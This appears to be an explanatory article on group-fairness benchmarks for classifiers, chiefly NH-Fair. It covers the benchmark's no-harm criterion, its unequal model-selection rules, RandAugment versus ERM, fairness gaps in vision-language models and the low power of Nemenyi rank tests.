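Tree-based models remain a reasonable default, but a model can perform equally across groups and still perform poorly. In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026), a tree ensemble without any fairness method had an AUROC between 0.683 and 0.694 in every racial and ethnic group, but missed 37% to 41% of readmissions in each.

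Two other benchmarks from 2024, FFB and ABCFair, compare methods for group fairness. Tan and colleagues point out that FFB mostly covers methods from before 2021 and lacks systematic tuning, while ABCFair covers only tabular data and uses fixed hyperparameters. The limited tuning in both benchmarks makes it harder to tell whether a method performs poorly because it is weak or because it was badly tuned.

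### NH-Fair and the no-harm criterion

Tan and colleagues designed NH-Fair, published in February 2026, to address these problems for images. They tuned ERM and thirteen alternatives separately on each dataset and averaged the results over five runs.

| Dataset | Task | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair or not | Men, women |
| UTKFace | Sex | White, non-white |
| FairFace | Race, in seven categories | Men, women |
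| Facet | Whether a face is visible | Men, women |
| HAM10000 | Malignant skin lesion or not | Younger, older (divided at 60) |
| Fitz17k | Malignant skin condition or not | Lighter, darker skin |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water, land background |

"NH" stands for "no harm". A model $f$ meets the no-harm criterion if its risk in every group $a$ is no higher than that of the tuned ERM model:

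$$R_a(f) \le R_a(f_{\text{ERM}}) \quad\text{for every group } a$$

This rules out levelling down, but the criterion alone does not require a smaller gap. A model that raises one group's accuracy by five points and the other's by one would meet it even if the first group was already ahead.

The next table averages the published results over the six datasets of people, using AUROC for the two skin datasets and accuracy for the others. The last two columns show the differences between the groups, so lower is better.

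| Method | Overall | Worse group | Gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.0 | 79.9 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| RandAugment (random changes to images) | 82.7 | 80.6 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| LAFTR (adversarial removal) | 82.4 | 80.2 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| FSCL (similar features for a class across groups) | 82.1 | 80.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Resampling | 81.8 | 79.6 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Group DRO | 81.6 | 79.7 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
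| Last-layer retraining | 81.1 | 78.7 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| GapReg (fairness penalty) | 80.8 | 78.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| MCDP (fairness penalty) | 80.2 | 78.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Most methods score within about one point of ERM on the worse group. LAFTR's lead comes entirely from Facet, where its score had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across runs.

The two penalties, MCDP and GapReg, more than halved the equalised odds gap but lowered accuracy. On CelebA, MCDP reduced the difference between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions from 32.8 to 6.9 points, but lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex from 83.8% to 77.1%. GapReg cut the equalised odds gap on CelebA from 18.1 to 6.1 points and lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex by only 0.6 points.

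RandAugment improved results most consistently, although its designers did not intend it as a fairness method. It applies random changes such as rotations and shifts to the training images and needs no group labels. Tan and colleagues left out colour changes, which could have altered skin tone. By their count, RandAugment did better than ERM for both groups on all seven test sets, while FSCL did so on four and group DRO on one.

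NH-Fair describes RandAugment's benefits as gains in parity, but it mainly raised both groups' performance, and the gap between them was narrower than ERM's on only two of the seven datasets. Training with RandAugment still minimises an equally weighted average loss. DomainBed's ERM baseline already included strong augmentation, whereas NH-Fair's used only random horizontal flips. The result is therefore better evidence for a stronger version of ERM than for an alternative to it.

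### Unequal selection rules

NH-Fair's main comparison uses one rule to select the ERM model and another to select models for the other methods. For ERM, Tan and colleagues picked the model whose scores were closest to the best that any candidate reached in each group. For each other method, they took the model with the smallest gap between groups among those that beat this ERM model in both groups on validation data. If there were none, they took the one with the smallest gap among models that improved the worse group at the better group's expense. If there were none of those either, they took the harmful model closest to ERM.

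The first rule selects for high scores, while the second selects mostly for small gaps and can therefore favour a less accurate model. Tan and colleagues also report results for three methods with every model selected by overall performance. The table shows how many percentage points each alternative scored above or below ERM in the worse group.

| Dataset | RandAugment, main rules | RandAugment, common rule | Group DRO, main rules | Group DRO, common rule |
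|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| UTKFace | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| FairFace | +1.4 | +1.4 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| Facet | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| HAM10000 | 0.0 | +1.7 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Fitz17k | +1.8 | +1.7 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Waterbirds | +0.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

The common rule makes RandAugment and group DRO look slightly better on average, mainly because of HAM10000, where scores varied by two to three points between runs. It strengthens the case for RandAugment and leaves group DRO roughly level with ERM. NH-Fair does not publish results under a common rule for the other methods, so their rankings are less certain.

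Selection on validation data was also unreliable for some methods. Last-layer retraining appeared to help both groups on all seven validation sets but did so on only two test sets, probably because the method normally fits its final layer to validation data, which makes its validation scores too optimistic.

### Why gains on Waterbirds may not carry over

In NH-Fair, last-layer retraining raised accuracy on the worse background in Waterbirds from 84.2% to 89.1% and cut the equalised odds gap from 33.5 to 2.2 points. On the six datasets of people, however, it lowered the worse group's score by 1.2 points on average. Tan and colleagues therefore warn that Waterbirds may overstate how well a method will work for demographic groups, where differences are often subtler and more persistent.

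On Waterbirds, removing one spurious feature closes most of the performance gap between groups, but groups of patients can also differ in how common a disease is, how accurate the labels are and how hard the diagnosis is. Zong and colleagues suggest that many fairness methods fail because each targets one source of bias, while real datasets contain several.

A method that works on Waterbirds is more likely to help on data about people when the data contain a similarly strong spurious correlation and the failures are concentrated in a small group defined by both attribute and label. When the CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, for example, sex is a strong spurious feature, and group DRO greatly improves accuracy on blond men. NH-Fair instead uses CelebA to predict wavy hair and measures accuracy for all men and all women.

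### Vision-language models

Large vision-language models learn from far more varied images than NH-Fair's training sets contain, so their accuracy might differ less between groups. Tan and colleagues tested this without training the models on the benchmark. They showed each model a photograph and asked, for example, whether the person had wavy hair. The table gives the accuracy for whichever group scored lower on each of the four datasets of people they used.

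| Dataset | ERM | LLaVA-1.6 34B | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.8 | 32.7 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 80.5 |
| UTKFace | 91.8 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| FairFace | 66.3 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 53.5 |
| Facet | 64.3 | 58.0 | 63.8 | 57.3 | 64.6 |

All four models beat ERM on UTKFace, but none did on CelebA or FairFace. ERM has an advantage on CelebA because it was trained on the dataset's labels. A model without that training may separate wavy from straight hair differently than the annotators did. The vision-language models may have had a different advantage, since their pretraining data could include some of the test images.

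Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. On these four datasets, the average gap grew from 4.1 to 6.3 points between the smallest and largest LLaVA models, and from 3.1 to 3.7 for Qwen. It shrank from 6.6 to 3.1 for Gemma, although the middle-sized Gemma model had an even smaller gap of 2.5.

The wording of the question can matter more than the size of the model. Tan and colleagues found broadly similar results across different wordings, with a few exceptions. In one large exception, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma's gap between men and women on CelebA was 1.8 points with the original question and 23.6 with a paraphrase. A small gap on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model treats two groups equally.

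These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Their accuracies are weak evidence about current models, but their sensitivity to wording is a reason to test newer models with several prompts.

### What a tie with ERM leaves open

A serious gap may remain even when a method matches ERM. NH-Fair's tuned ERM was 6.8 points less accurate for one sex than for the other on CelebA. In the Stanford data, ERM's AUROC for predicting death was 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44 and 0.73 for those aged 75 to 89. Some of this difference may be unavoidable, because even an ideal predictor can do worse on a group whose outcomes are harder to predict. But the failure of the alternatives does not show how much is unavoidable, since none of them adds information about the patients.

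Benchmarks that test one attribute at a time can also miss gaps. In a small experiment on UTKFace, Tan and colleagues combined race with age and found that the gaps between the resulting groups could be severe. Careful tuning reduced the gaps without lowering overall accuracy much.

Whether ERM is good enough also depends on the fairness criterion. If the aim is the highest accuracy for the worse-served group, ERM with augmentation is among the best options in NH-Fair. If the law or the application requires similar error rates, a penalty such as GapReg does much better than ERM, though it lowers accuracy somewhat.

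Two fairness criteria can disagree about the same model. *OphMAE* (2026) compares two models for diagnosing eye diseases, and neither was closer to equality on every disease, group and measure. AUROC was usually similar for men and women, but for one disease, a positive prediction from one of the models was 2.4 times as likely to be correct for women as for men. Such a difference can arise when a disease is more common in one sex, but it still affects how much a doctor should trust a positive result.

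The statistical tests behind the ties are weak. NH-Fair and MEDFAIR both rank the methods on each task and compare their average ranks with a Nemenyi test. With $k$ methods and $N$ tasks, two average ranks differ significantly only if they are at least this far apart:

$$q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

NH-Fair's test compares 13 methods on seven datasets. At the usual 5% level, the critical value $q$ is about 3.31, so two methods' average ranks must differ by about 6.9 places for the difference to be significant. ERM's average rank for the worse group's score, calculated from the published results, is about 6.1. A method that came first on every dataset would be only about five places ahead, so no method could have beaten ERM significantly on this measure.

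MEDFAIR's test is more sensitive because it covers more tasks. With 11 algorithms and 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, a difference of about 3.4 places in average rank would be statistically significant. The test could still miss a modest but consistent improvement.

Comparing two methods directly can reveal smaller differences. Under NH-Fair's common selection rule, RandAugment beat ERM for the worse group on all seven datasets. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all seven only 1.6% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because RandAugment stood out only after a comparison of thirteen alternatives.

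The same problem affects comparisons within small groups. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer* (2025) compares three leading skin cancer models with an ERM baseline. All three beat the baseline in every subgroup of one dataset, but one of them was not significantly better in any subgroup of a second dataset.

Among patients under 65 with the lightest skin type in the second dataset, two of the leading models differed by 24.7 points of AUROC. The difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −4.9 to 54.3 points), but the interval includes both no difference and one large enough to make one of the models unusable. To show that two models perform equally well, researchers would have to decide how large a difference matters and then show that the interval contains only smaller differences.
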